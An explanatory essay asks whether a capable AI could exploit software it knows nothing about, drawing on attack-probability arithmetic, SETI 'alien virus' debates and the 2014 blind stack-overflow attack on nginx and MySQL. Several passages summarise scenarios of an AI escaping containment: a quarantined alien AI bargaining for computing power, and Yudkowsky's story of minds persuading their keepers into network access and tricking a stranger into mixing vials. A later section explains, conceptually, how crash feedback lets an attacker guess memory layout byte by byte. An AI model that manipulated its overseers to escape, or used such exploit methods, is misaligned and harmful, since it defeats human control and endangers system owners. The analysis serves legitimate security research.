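# Can a capable AI exploit software it knows nothing about?

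## What "blind" means and how the odds of a guess are worked out

Attackers mainly get into computer systems by exploiting a mistake in the software or by persuading a person to let them in. To exploit a mistake, an attacker usually starts by reading the program's code, taking a copy of it apart, or looking up a flaw that somebody else has already described. AI models have become very good at this kind of study. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic held back its model Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting such flaws, as Bruce Schneier and David Lie recount in Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*. It is less clear how far a capable model would get against software it has never seen, with no code, no copy and perhaps no reply to anything it sends.

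Withholding the details of a system protects it if a working attack requires them, but adds little protection if general skill and enough tries are sufficient. Organisations are already acting on opposite views. The scheduling platform Cal.com stopped publishing its source code in April 2026. According to OECD's *Cal.com Closes Source Code Due to AI-Driven Security Threats* (2026), an entry in a public log of AI incidents, the company cited AI systems that rapidly find and exploit flaws. Its chief executive, Bailey Pumfleet, wrote that "open source is dead", as FOSS Force (2026) reported.

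The British government advises its departments to keep publishing their code. Its guidance, *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector*, acknowledges that publication "can modestly reduce attacker uncertainty and speed up analysis", and that AI may increase this effect. But attackers can already find weaknesses by probing running services or analysing the shipped program, and hiding the code doesn't fix them. The guidance also notes that outsiders may hold copies of code that was once public, which applies to any company in Cal.com's position.

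### The basic terms

The target is the program, machine or network that an attacker wants to get into. A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone make it do what its owner did not allow. The American standards agency NIST defines the word more broadly in *vulnerability*, to include weak procedures and controls. A vulnerability causes harm only if someone is able to exploit it and has a way to reach it, as the engineers' association IEEE explains. An exploit is the input or program that uses a vulnerability to gain access or control. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's makers do not yet know about and so have not fixed.

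Programmers write software as source code, which other programmers can read. For many products, a tool called a compiler then translates the source code into a compiled program, the machine-readable form in which the software ships. Most of the names and comments that made the source code easy to follow are lost, but the instructions remain, so a patient analyst can still work out what the program does. A company that sells the compiled program but keeps the source code secret therefore slows this analysis but doesn't prevent it. When a company runs its software only on its own servers, outsiders get neither form and see only the software's replies.

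### How much an attacker may know

Security testers have long sorted their work by what the tester learns beforehand. In a black-box test, as IEEE's *Penetration Testing* describes it, the tester receives the identity of the target and no internal documents. A white-box tester gets the full documentation, the source code and diagrams of the network. The definition in NIST's *White Box Testing* likewise assumes "explicit and substantial knowledge" of the internal structure. Even the black-box tester, though, knows whom to attack and can watch how the target reacts. Blindness calls for a finer scale:

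1. Nothing and no replies. The attacker does not know what software the target runs and sees no response to anything sent.
2. Outside-only access, often called black-box access. The attacker can send requests to a running system and see its replies, but has no copy of its code.
3. A compiled copy. The attacker can study the shipped program at leisure, on a private machine, where failed tries alert nobody.
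4. Source code. The attacker can read the program as its programmers wrote it.
5. A description of the flaw. The attacker knows what is wrong and roughly where, for instance from a public security notice.

Blind exploitation means attacking software with no source code, no compiled copy and no description of its flaws. This covers the first two levels, though in the strictest sense "blind" means only the first, where the attacker gets no replies. People often use the word for both levels, which causes confusion because getting some replies can make a big difference.

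The scale is a simplification. An attacker may have a description of a flaw without the source code, or have the source code of a program on a network they can't reach. They also can't normally learn from either source or compiled code how a particular owner has configured the program or which passwords protect it.

### General and target-specific knowledge

General knowledge is what an attacker knows about software, protocols and common mistakes before encountering the target. Target-specific knowledge is knowledge of the target's own code, version, settings or passwords. Common Criteria (2022), an international standard for evaluating the security of products, makes this distinction. It rates the difficulty of an attack by five factors: time, expertise, knowledge of the product, opportunity for access, and equipment. Expertise ranges from layman to expert and refers to generic subjects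 such as internet protocols. Knowledge of the product is graded separately, by how closely the developer guards the information. Public information is open to anyone, restricted information is shared with partners under a confidentiality agreement, sensitive information stays within particular teams, and critical information is known to only a few individuals.

The standard also lets the factors partly substitute for one another, so expertise can make up for a lack of time. It gives scores for adding the factors up, but states that the values have not been proved mathematically. A highly capable AI would rate as an expert in many fields and would work fast. The central uncertainty about blind exploitation is whether those two strengths can make up for a lack of knowledge about the target.

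Some secrets about a target are much easier to keep than others. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learned everything about it except the key. A key or password is small and can be replaced within minutes of a leak, while the design of a large program is extensive and slow to replace. An AI that doesn't know the design and an AI that doesn't know the password both lack knowledge specific to the target, but good security practice relies on the attacker not knowing the password.

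In practice, few targets are wholly unknown, because developers build them from common parts. Black Duck (2026) analysed 947 commercial codebases in 17 industries, and 98% contained open-source components, whose source code anyone may read, according to Data Centre Solutions' *2026 OSSRA report* (2026). A year earlier, Black Duck's *The OSSRA report* (2025) put the open-source share of a typical application at over 70%, with 981 components, up from 35% and 105 components in 2015. Black Duck sells software-security tools, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, and the code it audits may not be typical. Even if the true shares are a good deal lower, an attacker who has never seen a company's application has probably had access to much of its code.

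Some of those parts also have flaws that are already published. Help Net Security's *Open-source security debt grows across commercial software* (2026) reports a mean of 581 vulnerabilities per codebase in the same audits, up from 280 a year before, though a few extreme cases raise that mean. An attacker who has only outside access but can identify such a part can immediately look up a description of its flaw.

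Models trained on public code may already have this knowledge. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tested this with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from well-known open-source projects. They showed each model a task's identifying label and a few fragments of the bug report, but no project files. Human experts judged whether the model's output contained details of the task that were not in the prompt. For every model tested, more than 65% of the tasks showed clear signs of such recall. In more than 18%, the model recalled the repair or its tests in concrete detail.

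Chen and colleagues then disguised the projects by rewording the bug reports, renaming files and functions, and reordering and rewriting parts of the code, without changing what the programs did. The models' success rate at fixing the bugs fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points, and renaming caused the largest drop of any single change. On tasks written after the models' release, the same disguise did not lower the success rate, although the models needed more steps. The comparison is good evidence that familiarity with the projects accounted for part of the original scores. The tasks were repairs, not attacks, so the figures do not carry over directly to exploits. They do show that a tester who gives a model no code cannot assume the model hasn't already seen it.

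A model should get less help from familiarity when the software is unusual. Schneier and Lie argued in a Schneier on Security essay that models do best on popular open-source projects and worst on systems unlike their training material, such as industrial controls, medical-device firmware and the software of regional banks. This was reasoning rather than measurement, and models have improved a great deal since. They added that an attacker with experience in one of those fields could supply the knowledge the model lacked. A reader commented that software in these fields is typically so insecure that nobody needs an advanced model to find its flaws. Both points can be true, because obscure software is unfamiliar to attackers but also lacks the outside reviewers who would have found its mistakes.

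### What a click is worth

Feedback is anything the target's behaviour reveals after a try, even just whether it crashed. An imaginary lock can show how much feedback can matter. It has four wheels with 256 positions each, so there are 256 × 256 × 256 × 256, or about 4.3 billion, combinations.

Suppose first that the lock gives no sign until all four wheels are right. Someone who tries the combinations without repeating any will need about half of them on average, or roughly 2.1 billion tries. At one try a second, that takes 68 years. Now suppose that each wheel clicks when it reaches its correct position. The guesser can settle the wheels one at a time, in about 128 tries each on average, and open the lock after about 512 tries. At the same pace, that takes under nine minutes.

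For *n* wheels with *k* positions each, the silent lock takes about *k*ⁿ/2 tries and the clicking lock about *nk*/2. Adding a fifth wheel would multiply the tries for the silent lock by 256, to about 550 billion, but would add only 128 tries for the clicking lock.

Target-specific knowledge and general knowledge both shorten the search too. A guesser who has seen the owner set two of the wheels has target-specific knowledge, which leaves 65,536 combinations on the silent lock, or 32,768 tries on average. Another guesser has never seen this lock but has the general knowledge that owners of such locks use only 16 favourite positions on each wheel, which also leaves 65,536 combinations. Only the second guesser runs the risk that the whole shortened search fails, which happens if this owner is an exception.

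An attacker who sees no replies is worse off than anyone in these examples, because even the silent lock visibly opens when a guess is right. This attacker has to choose every combination in advance and cannot learn from any of them. A list of 512 combinations, enough on average to open the clicking lock, would have about a one in 8.4 million chance of containing the right one.

Real systems have accidentally revealed when part of a guess was right. *Hints for Computer System Design* (Lampson, 1983) describes a case in Tenex, an early operating system. Its designers had added a three-second delay after each wrong password to stop rapid guessing, but they overlooked a difference in the system's responses that let a guesser confirm a password one character at a time. A password of *n* characters then took 64*n* tries on average instead of 128ⁿ/2. For eight characters, that is 512 tries instead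 of about 36 quadrillion.

Clicks help only while the combination stays the same. If the owner resets all four wheels at random after every wrong try, what the guesser has learned becomes useless. Every try then has the same one-in-4.3-billion chance, and the average number of tries rises to 4.3 billion. Operating systems apply a related idea when they place the parts of a program at unpredictable positions in memory. How often those positions change, and what an attacker learns from a failed try, can therefore matter as much as how many positions there are. An agent, an AI model that runs tools and takes many steps towards a goal by itself, also gains so much from outside-only access because it can use each reply to choose its next try.

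### One target or any target

The lock example concerns a single owner and a guesser with time to spare. Consider instead an attacker who has prepared one attack and cannot find out beforehand whether it fits. Suppose that the target runs the product the attacker has guessed with probability 0.3, that if so it runs the guessed version with probability 0.2, and that if both guesses are right the attack works with probability 0.1. These numbers are invented; experiments that give or withhold information about a target supply measured ones. The chance that one try succeeds is

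0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.006, or 0.6%.

Each unknown lowers the odds of success because the probabilities multiply. An attacker who learned the product and version in advance would have a 10% chance, almost 17 times that of a blind attacker. Repeating the same attack against the same target helps much less, because in 94% of cases the target does not run that version of that product, and the attack fails however many times the attacker sends it.

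If the attacker sends it to 1,000 different targets, and each attempt independently has a 0.994 chance of failing, the probability that every attempt fails is 0.994^1,000, or about 0.0024. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore about 99.8%, and the attacker can expect around six successes. With only 116 targets, at least one success is more likely than not.

That calculation depends heavily on the targets being independent. If all 1,000 ran identical software with identical settings, and success depended only on those, the attack would work against all of them or none, and the chance of any success would stay at 0.6%. Real organisations fall between these extremes. Many share popular products, so successes tend to come in batches, and the rest may be on alert after a first wave of failed attacks.

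*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* distinguishes scalable attacks, whose cost hardly depends on the number of people attacked, from targeted attacks, which take effort for each victim. Scalable attacks reach vastly more people, so a targeted attacker has to make up the difference by choosing victims of above-average value. An AI agent that studied each target cheaply would weaken that trade-off, because it could use some knowledge of each target while attacking thousands.

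A blind attacker's chance of getting into a particular target is thus different from its chance of getting into at least one of many. In the invented example, the attacker almost certainly can't get into a particular target but almost certainly can get into some target, with the same attack and the same ignorance in both cases. A hospital that wants to know whether its own records are safe needs the odds for that one target, while a criminal who will take money from anyone only needs to know whether the attack will work somewhere.

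## Thought experiments about an attacker who knows nothing

In practice, few attackers know nothing about their target and get no reply from it, because people who break into computers use much the same machines as the people who build them. Such an attacker appears in two long-running debates. In one, an extraterrestrial civilisation sends Earth a computer virus. In the other, a mind far faster than any human's tries to work out an unfamiliar world from very little data.

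### A computer virus from another star

Astronomers in the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) mostly listen for artificial radio signals. Starting in 1999, the SETI@home project used millions of volunteers' personal computers to analyze recordings from one large telescope. In *The Ultimate Hacker* (2004), Richard Carrigan, a particle physicist at the Fermi National Accelerator Laboratory, warned that a signal might carry harmful information, much as a rock from space might carry germs. He wanted astronomers to decontaminate signals before using them. According to the SETI League's *Computer Security Expert Rejects Hacker Hypothesis* (2005), he had in mind something like the precautions taken with the first moon rocks in 1969.

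A second paper by Carrigan, which Centauri Dreams' *The Ultimate SETI Signal* (2006) summarises, argues that a message could hide its purpose by being too long for anyone to read before a computer processed it. Even with current technology, a sender can transmit large amounts of data between stars cheaply. A desktop operating system takes up about 1 gigabyte, and everything a person learns up to the end of graduate school takes up perhaps 1 to 10 gigabytes. This is a fair reason for caution about the contents, but a hidden virus would also have to take effect on a computer that the sender has never seen and that merely stores or analyses the signal.

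Turchin's *The Global Catastrophic Risks of Finding Extraterrestrial AI Message During SETI* records two objections that programmers raised to this step. One is that computers keep data and programs in separate regions of memory. The other is that programming languages are unique products of human technology whose structure nobody could guess from afar. The first objection is weak, since exploits are designed to get past such barriers, but the second is much stronger. A reader commenting on Schneier's *Malware from Space* (2018) pointed out that the sender would have no copy of Windows, iOS or Android to study, and no suitable machine on which to test the attack.

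Another reader replied there that the sender need not know the machine, because all general-purpose computers are equivalent. They are equivalent in that any of them can imitate any other, but only once someone has programmed it to do so. Until then, instructions written for one machine are meaningless on a different one, so the equivalence only helps a sender whose recipient cooperates.

Seth Shostak of the SETI Institute was calm for a more practical reason, according to SC Media's *ET could hack internet*. SETI radio experiments average the incoming signal, which destroys any complex message. But this protects astronomers only while they are searching. Once they had found a signal, they would surely try to record its full content.

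Marcus Leech quantified the programmers' second objection in *Testing the SETI-Hacker Hypothesis*. He had been a security area director at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops the internet's technical standards. His assumptions favoured the sender. He assumed that the sender had guessed, perhaps from hints in television broadcasts, that human computers use binary logic and group their bits in eights. He also assumed that the astronomers recorded every bit, at about 10 kilobytes a second.

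Even so, the sender doesn't know how the receiving program arranges its memory, for which Leech allows 10⁸ possibilities, or where in memory the relevant part lies, for which he allows 10⁹. Because no reply comes back, the sender can't confirm one guess before making the other. Only one combination in 10¹⁷ is right, and transmitting them all would take about 80 million years.

Even if a correct guess gains entry, the message must also contain a program that runs on the unknown machine and spreads to others. Leech assumes that this program takes 800 bytes and that the sender picks them at random. He guesses that about one sequence in 10¹⁹⁹¹ would work, which makes the overall chance of success on a single try around 10⁻²⁰⁰⁸.

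That last figure is less informative than it looks, because an intelligent sender would not write programs by picking bytes at random. If it knew the machine's language and the conventions of its operating system, it could write the 800 bytes directly, and the factor of 10¹⁹⁹¹ would disappear. Almost all of Leech's number comes from assuming that the sender lacks this knowledge and guesses at random. A better calculation would count the plausible machine languages, which nobody has done. The qualitative argument still holds, because no law of nature determines which pattern of bits means "add". Leech makes the same point about computer networks by listing eleven designs that people used before most of the world settled on the internet's.

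A distant sender would also be working from old information. Another reader of Schneier's post noted that only about 30 stars lie within 15 light years. If a civilisation 15 light years away studied Earth's broadcasts and replied at once, a message reaching Earth in 2018 would be based on the technology of 1988.

Leech generally thinks little of security through obscurity, but he remarks that this is one of the very few threats it adequately counters. When a company such as Cal.com hides its source code, attackers can't read that one program, but they still know the programming languages, protocols and common components, none of which Leech's sender knows.

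### Messages that people help to run

Hippke and Learned (2018), in *Interstellar Communication. IX. Message Decontamination Is Impossible*, accept that a simple message is technically harmless. If the bits form a black-and-white picture, people can print it and study it on paper, and only its meaning could hurt anyone. But a long message may contain compressed data, and unpacking that takes billions of steps, which only a computer can carry out. The instructions for unpacking are a program, so anyone who wants to read such a message must run code from an unknown sender.

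Hippke and Learned then imagine a message containing an artificial intelligence that presents itself as a friendly library. A cautious government runs it on an isolated computer on the moon, with remote-controlled bombs to end the experiment. The researchers have to talk to the program to learn anything, which gives it a chance to bargain. It might offer a cure for cancer in return for 10% more computing power. Hippke and Learned expect a sufficiently intelligent program to talk its way out eventually.

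Their argument for eventual escape rests on repeated chances. If the probability of escape is *p* in each year, the probability of at least one escape in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 1% a year, this is about 10% after ten years, 50% after 69 years and 87% after 200. To conclude that escape is certain in the long run, they must also assume that the yearly chance does not shrink towards zero and that the keepers never end the experiment.

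"Impossible to decontaminate with certainty" is also a weak claim. Most large programs written on Earth can't be proven safe either, and people run them every day. Hippke and Learned consider the risk very small and the possible benefit very large, and they "strongly encourage" people to read an incoming message. Schneier thought humanity was more likely to be enslaved by malicious AIs.

Still, their scenario changes what the sender has to know. A reader's comment at Centauri Dreams had already made this point in 2006. A virus must exploit a specific vulnerability in a particular kind of machine, so if a signal worked as a virus, that would be strong evidence that it came from Earth. A "Trojan horse", a program that people run because they want what it seems to offer, needs no such vulnerability, because the sender can describe a computer of its own design and supply the code for it.

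McConnell (2021), in *All Your Base Are Belong To Us!*, explains how such a description might work. The sender starts with a list of sums that contain an unfamiliar symbol:

- 2 ? 2 = 4
- 1 ? 2 = 3
- 1 ? 3 = 4

The first line fits addition, multiplication or raising to a power, but of these the second fits only addition. Similar puzzles can teach symbols for comparing numbers, storing them, and choosing between two actions. With a handful of these symbols, a reader can build an interpreter, a program that runs instructions written in the sender's language on an ordinary human-built computer. Paul Fitzpatrick, formerly of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has built a complete language of this type, CosmicOS, from four basic symbols.

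One commenter, a professional programmer for over 13 years, doubted that anyone would understand alien software, because even code that colleagues had written recently was often a struggle. Another replied that analysts regularly decipher malware whose makers tried to make it unreadable. Software from a sender who wanted to be understood should be easier to follow than either, provided the sender guessed correctly what its readers would find obvious.

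Turchin describes the full version, in which the message contains a beacon to attract attention, an introduction to the language, plans for a simple computer, a program, and bait to persuade people to run it, such as medical knowledge or protection from an enemy. Nobody would have to build the computer, because an existing one could simulate it. At 100 bits a second, the rate Turchin suggests, a year of transmission would carry about 0.4 gigabytes. Turchin adds that many groups would probably obtain the message, so one reckless or curious group would be enough, and that governments might race to run the program for fear that a rival would run it first.

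The versions of the threat make quite different demands:

| Version | What the sender must get right | What people on Earth must do |
|---|---|---|
| A virus in the signal | The machine, its software and a vulnerability in it | Record and process the signal |
| A compressed message with hidden harm | An explanation of how to unpack it | Write and run the unpacking program |
| An AI with its own computer | An explanation of the computer, a program small enough to send, and a convincing reason to run it | Simulate the computer, run the program and give it some way to act |

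With each step down the table, the attacker needs less knowledge of human machines and more cooperation from people. The last version also needs an extraterrestrial civilisation that wants to do harm, is close enough to send a lot of data, and knows how to make an AI compact enough to transmit. Even then, the program starts inside a simulated machine with no knowledge of the network outside, and it needs replies to learn about that network. The people who translate the message, run the program and answer its questions make up for what the sender doesn't know.

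Specialists have since come to similar views. In *Pluribus and the Alien Trojan Horse*, Cooper and Ejaz (2026) say that a computer virus from space is implausible and that an alien AI is a far greater risk, though still a small one. Michael Garrett, who is leading the revision of the principles that SETI researchers follow after a detection, told them that a quarantined program from a very advanced civilisation would probably always pose some risk of connecting to the outside. He also said that the new protocols do not expressly address the risk.

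### What a faster mind could work out

Leech assumed that the sender was probably not orders of magnitude smarter than humans. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, drops that assumption in *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story with an accompanying argument. He casts humanity as the superior mind and asks how much it could learn from very little data.

In the story, the average IQ is 140 and people of Einstein's ability are one in a thousand. One night the stars begin to brighten or dim by a factor of 256, one star each second. Analysts treat the changes as bits. After 96 bits they can tell the sequence is highly repetitive. After about four and a half hours, at bit 16,385, the sequence starts to repeat approximately, which suggests the rows of a grid. The first grid is complete after 4,194,304 bits, or about seven weeks.

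After years of study, researchers have two leading theories. One holds that the grid is a flat picture of objects in a five-dimensional space, and the other that it encodes a kind of mathematical automaton. To guard against theories that merely fit the data in hindsight, researchers show new students only the first 32 rows and test how well their ideas predict the other 224. Ten years later a second grid arrives. Its first 128 bits fit small movements of objects in the five-dimensional space and look nothing like what the automaton theory predicts. Researchers make a major correction to their physics after the third grid, learn little from the fourth, and find that the fifth looks almost exactly as they expected.

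Yudkowsky concludes from this that human scientists, Einstein included, have come nowhere near using their observations efficiently. He argues that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis". In theory, each new bit can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability, so 32 well-chosen bits would be enough to identify the right combination on the imaginary four-wheel lock.

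"Well-chosen" is essential because, as Yudkowsky explains, a bit conveys nothing about a quantity it doesn't correlate with. A detailed photograph of the outside of the lock may contain millions of bits but none about the combination.

The humans in the story then realise that they live in a simulation run by slow and rather dim aliens. They infer what they can of the aliens' psychology from the pictures and plan their escape, but they do not break into anything yet. The aliens explain how to signal back only after a million years. In the aliens' time, the humans then take half an hour to learn about them through conversation and persuade them to grant access to their internet. They discover the network's protocols in another five minutes and do "some trivial cracking". Later they trick a stranger into mixing the contents of some vials received by post.

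The story is a modest account of breaking into unknown software. The humans work out physics and a rough psychology by inference alone, but they get network access from people who agree to give it, and they learn the protocols by using the network. Yudkowsky says the break-in is trivial and doesn't describe it. The story supports the view that a fast mind could learn a great deal from replies, but it doesn't depict an attack by someone who knows nothing about the software.

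The claim about the apple drew the sharpest criticism. The pseudonymous computational physicist titotal took it to mean that a superintelligence would rank the correct law of gravity highly after seeing almost nothing. He grants that the first images rule out an enormous number of possible worlds, and that two or three might be enough to infer solid objects and movement in three dimensions. But he argues that the gains soon shrink, so that once 20 frames have shown a constant acceleration, the 21st adds very little. More data also doesn't help if it is the wrong data. A 400-megapixel photograph taken with the lens cap on is no better than one from a toy camera.

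Two falling apples look like evidence against Newton's theory, since both move towards the ground and not towards each other. The attraction between two small apples half a metre apart is a few trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with billions of times that force. A constant force from the ground or a camera on board an accelerating spaceship would explain the video more simply than an unseen planet. Physicists separated such explanations by building apparatus to isolate one variable at a time.

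titotal also included two pictures for readers to ponder, one of an apple and one of grass, and then revealed that both came from computer graphics. Neither program contained Newtonian gravity or general relativity, so nobody could have correctly deduced from them that the pictured world obeyed either.

Part of the disagreement comes from reading the claim in different ways. Yudkowsky wrote that general relativity would be on the list of hypotheses, and titotal showed that the video isn't enough to pick it out from the list. Both can be right. An attacker who has the right guess somewhere on a list of a million is nearly as well off as one who knows the answer, provided they can try guesses quickly and see when one works. The list is of little use to an attacker who can send only one message and gets no reply.

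### A test on real people

In 2022, a member of the forum LessWrong tried to settle part of the argument by experiment. The announcement, *Contest*, gave readers an unexplained binary file that stood in for an alien message, and about two weeks to describe the process that had produced it. They could work together.

Participants needed two days to solve it. According to *Alien Message Contest Solution*, the file recorded a process that starts with a few numbers and makes new ones from them by simple arithmetic. One participant wrote a short program that reproduced all 2,095 numbers in the file exactly. The organiser took this as evidence that intelligence can unravel strange but structured data.

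The result is less impressive as a test of ignorance. The file stored its numbers in the standard format that computers use for decimals. One participant recognised this early, using general knowledge about human computers that Leech's extraterrestrial lacks, and the person who solved the puzzle said that it had saved a lot of time. The file also contained every step of the process, whereas a real observer would see only scattered measurements. The organiser regretted both choices and called the task a little too easy.

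The discussion of *Challenge*, a later and harder puzzle, lists computing conventions that could have been different. Engineers have built decimal computers, and machines that handled data in 36-bit units, which do not divide evenly into groups of eight bits. Picture and sound formats leave out details that people would not notice. A mind with different senses would have no particular reason to expect these choices.

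### Does unpredictability protect a target?

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue that chaos sets a firmer limit on prediction. In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially, so long-range prediction fails even for someone who perfectly knows the laws governing it. Weather simulations become useless after about ten days. In pinball, the uncertainty in the ball's position grows roughly fivefold with each bounce off a disk. Measuring the ball's starting position a million times more precisely would therefore extend a prediction by fewer than nine bounces, because 5⁹ is almost two million.

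The replies mostly accept the physics but dispute its importance. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* objects that the same reasoning would prove that humans can't plan, when they clearly can. Showing that a superintelligence would gain little would require showing that humans have already found nearly all the regularities in the world, and there is no good reason to think they have. Other replies emphasise control. One reader of the LessWrong edition of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* observed that a good pinball player keeps the ball where the flippers can still reach it. A reply to *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* argues more generally that the better someone can control outcomes, the less they need accurate long-range forecasts.

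This answer works for someone who can observe the system and respond, as a pinball player watches the ball and reacts, but it doesn't help a blind attacker. In the LessWrong discussion, one participant noted that anyone steering a chaotic system has to keep intervening, because the system drifts off course once contact is lost. An attacker who sends one message and receives nothing back can't make those corrections.

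Chaos is an odd model for software, because engineers design computers so that the same program, input and starting state give the same result, and they work hard to keep physical noise out. When they do let noise in, it is often to choose keys that nobody can predict. Heninger and Johnson's limit therefore applies most directly to the parts of a computer that are random by design. They suggest that it may also apply to people, who would be harder to manipulate if their behaviour were partly unpredictable. A critic answered that ordinary people manipulate one another all the time without predicting anyone's exact thoughts.

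### Sharper guesses and arbitrary facts

Intelligence can help a mind guess better among the possibilities it can think of, but it can't recover an arbitrary fact that its observations give no information about. This distinction explains most of what each side gets right.

McConnell's unknown symbol is a case of the first kind. The reader already knows addition, multiplication and powers, and a few sums are enough to tell which one the symbol means. People can do this with very faint clues. Expertium's *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For "Magic" Is Pretty Low* gives the example of Trevor Rainbolt, who correctly guessed that a photograph of nothing but blue sky came from Indonesia. Videos of such feats may leave out his wrong guesses. But if he does better than chance, the photograph must contain some trace of where it was taken, and he must have learned to recognise it. Someone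 who says that data contain no information about a fact may have failed to notice that information.

Suppose that an arbitrary secret has *N* equally likely values and that nothing the attacker has observed depends on it. The observations then leave every value equally likely, so the best possible guess succeeds with probability 1/*N*. An attacker who sends *m* different guesses and gets no replies succeeds with probability *m*/*N*. Neither probability depends on the attacker's intelligence. If the owner of the four-wheel lock chose the combination at random and left no traces, a superintelligence and a child have the same one chance in 4.3 billion of guessing it. A superintelligence would do better than a child if the owner had picked a birthday, because some combinations would then be more likely than others.

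Some facts can be worked out in principle but not in practice. The organiser of the LessWrong contest said that a cryptographic generator, a program that turns a short secret number into a long and random-looking stream, would have made the puzzle nearly impossible. A mind with unlimited computing power, the kind Yudkowsky's theoretical limit refers to, could try every short program and every secret number until one reproduced the file. A real mind, however clever, would take too long unless it found a weakness in the generator.

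Carrigan's virus fails this test because it depends on many historical conventions that a distant sender could hardly observe. A self-explaining message passes because the sender chooses the conventions and teaches them. Yudkowsky's humans do well where the pictures reflect regular physics, and they learn the aliens' network protocols only after gaining access. titotal's objection applies when observations exist but contain almost no information about the fact in question.

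The thought experiments don't show how an AI would fare against a program on Earth, because they can't establish how much of real software is arbitrary. Some features of a program follow from its job. Software that accepts text, for example, has to store the text somewhere. Other features come from standards and components that thousands of programs share, and a model trained on public code may know those well. A programmer's private habits are harder to guess, and a number drawn at random when the program starts is harder still.

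The odds depend heavily on how much general knowledge narrows the search. Leech chose his 10⁸ and 10⁹ "for sake of argument", and they gave a wait of 80 million years, not counting any attempts to supply a working program. If general knowledge reduced the 10¹⁷ combinations to 100,000, the same transmitter could send them all in about 43 minutes. Yudkowsky assumed the opposite extreme when he called the break-in trivial. The true figure for a program depends on how its makers built it, and people can measure it only by attacking real software without some of the usual knowledge.

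## The 2014 demonstration of an attack without a copy of the program

Long before AI models could write exploits, Bittau, Belay and colleagues at Stanford University (2014) tested whether an attacker could break into a service without its source code or compiled program. They acknowledged in *Hacking Blind* that this goal "may seem unattainable" at first.

Attackers seemed to need a copy of the program because of how exploits had come to work. Modern processors can refuse to run anything stored in memory meant for data, so an attacker usually can't just send in new code. Instead, the attacker has to reuse pieces of code already in the target, and must know exactly where they are. Attackers normally find them in their own copy of the compiled program, which must match the target's exactly. Bittau and colleagues compared three copies of the same version of nginx, a popular web server, each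 from a different release of Debian Linux. The size and starting position of the code differed in all three, and a difference of one byte is enough to defeat an exploit prepared in advance.

An attacker without a copy of the program does not know its design or the two random values that protect it. One is the program's location in memory. The other is a check value that many programs keep in memory, and they stop running if it has been overwritten.

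### Three servers

The law prevented the team from attacking companies' live services, so they set up three targets of their own. The first was nginx, with a flaw published in 2013. It represented open-source software that the owner has compiled privately, so outsiders know the source code but not the resulting program. The second was the database MySQL with yaSSL, an encryption library that had a published flaw. It represented a proprietary service that an attacker suspects of containing a common component. The third was a small server written by a colleague. The team had no information about its source code, its compiled program or even what it did.

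The automated tool, Braille, gained control of all three, each in under 4,000 requests and at most about 20 minutes. The attack on nginx took about 2,400 requests and one minute. MySQL was slower because it needed time to restart after each crash. Braille was not tuned to any target. Its user only had to supply a way to crash the server and a way to tell whether it had crashed.

Of the three targets, the colleague's server comes closest to software that the attacker knows nothing about. The team noticed from the server's replies alone that one kind of message made it fail. But the server was a toy that happened to have the right kind of flaw, and it started a new process for every connection, which gave the attacker practically unlimited tries. For the other two targets, the attackers began with a public description of the flaw. Three successes on three chosen targets show that the attack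 is possible, but they are little evidence of how often it would work.

### What a crash reveals

Each try told the attacker one thing, whether the server had crashed. That is a single bit of information, like the click of a wheel in the imaginary lock. Bittau and colleagues calculated how many tries it takes on average to overcome the random placement of a program in memory, with and without using this feedback to settle the answer piece by piece:

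| System | Plain guessing | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Linux | 2¹⁵ (32,768) | 512 |
| 64-bit Linux | 2²⁷ (about 134 million) | 640 |
| 64-bit Mac OS X | 2¹⁵ (32,768) | 640 |

The 640 tries come from guessing five bytes one at a time, with each byte's 256 possible values taking 128 tries on average. At the pace of the nginx test, about 40 requests a second, guessing with feedback on each byte would take 16 seconds on 64-bit Linux, compared with 39 days for plain guessing.

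These figures cover only the random placement. The attacker also had to learn about the program itself, which is why the complete attacks took thousands of requests. But 4,000 yes-or-no answers carry at most 500 bytes of information, and the code of the attacked nginx version takes up about 390,000 bytes, so the crashes can't have revealed more than a tiny part of it.

General knowledge made up for much of what the team didn't know about the specific program. Compilers and operating systems arrange programs according to common conventions, so the team knew what sort of thing to look for. They could also search for one item at a time, so the total number of tries was the sum of the tries for each item rather than the product. Once the tool had gathered enough information, it could make the server send over its compiled program, so the rest of the attack was no longer blind.

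Earlier attackers had already used crashes as a signal when guessing repeatedly against 32-bit machines, where the number of possible positions was small. The organisers of the Pwnie Awards, annual prizes for security research, thought the idea was not particularly novel but found the implementation impressive.

### What the attack depended on

The attacker had to know an input that triggers a stack overflow, a flaw in which a program writes more data into a reserved area of its working memory than the area can hold. An attacker who does not know such an input must first look for a flaw by sending unusual messages and watching for failures. Bittau and colleagues considered this feasible, especially for parts of protocols that programmers often get wrong, but they did not measure how long it would take.

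Finding a crash might not be enough, either. An attacker could trigger the yaSSL flaw in three ways, only one of which avoided the check value. The team knew this from the source code, but an outsider would have had to discover the three separately and try each. The team also tested only simple stack overflows, and acknowledged that many vulnerabilities are more complex and affect other areas of memory.

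The service also had to restart after each crash, as many do because their owners want them to stay available. If a service stays down, the first wrong guess ends the attack. The attacker has then knocked the service offline, which can be serious, but has learned almost nothing and has not gained control of it.

Finally, the restarted service had to keep the same random secrets, or at least the ones that mattered for the flaw. Some servers create a replacement by copying a running process, and the copy inherits its memory layout. Others start the program from scratch, which randomises the layout again, so the attacker can no longer use earlier answers. MySQL restarted from scratch, and the attack succeeded only because the default settings left the main program at a fixed position and the flaw let the attacker avoid the check value. It would have failed if the main program's position had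 also been randomised.

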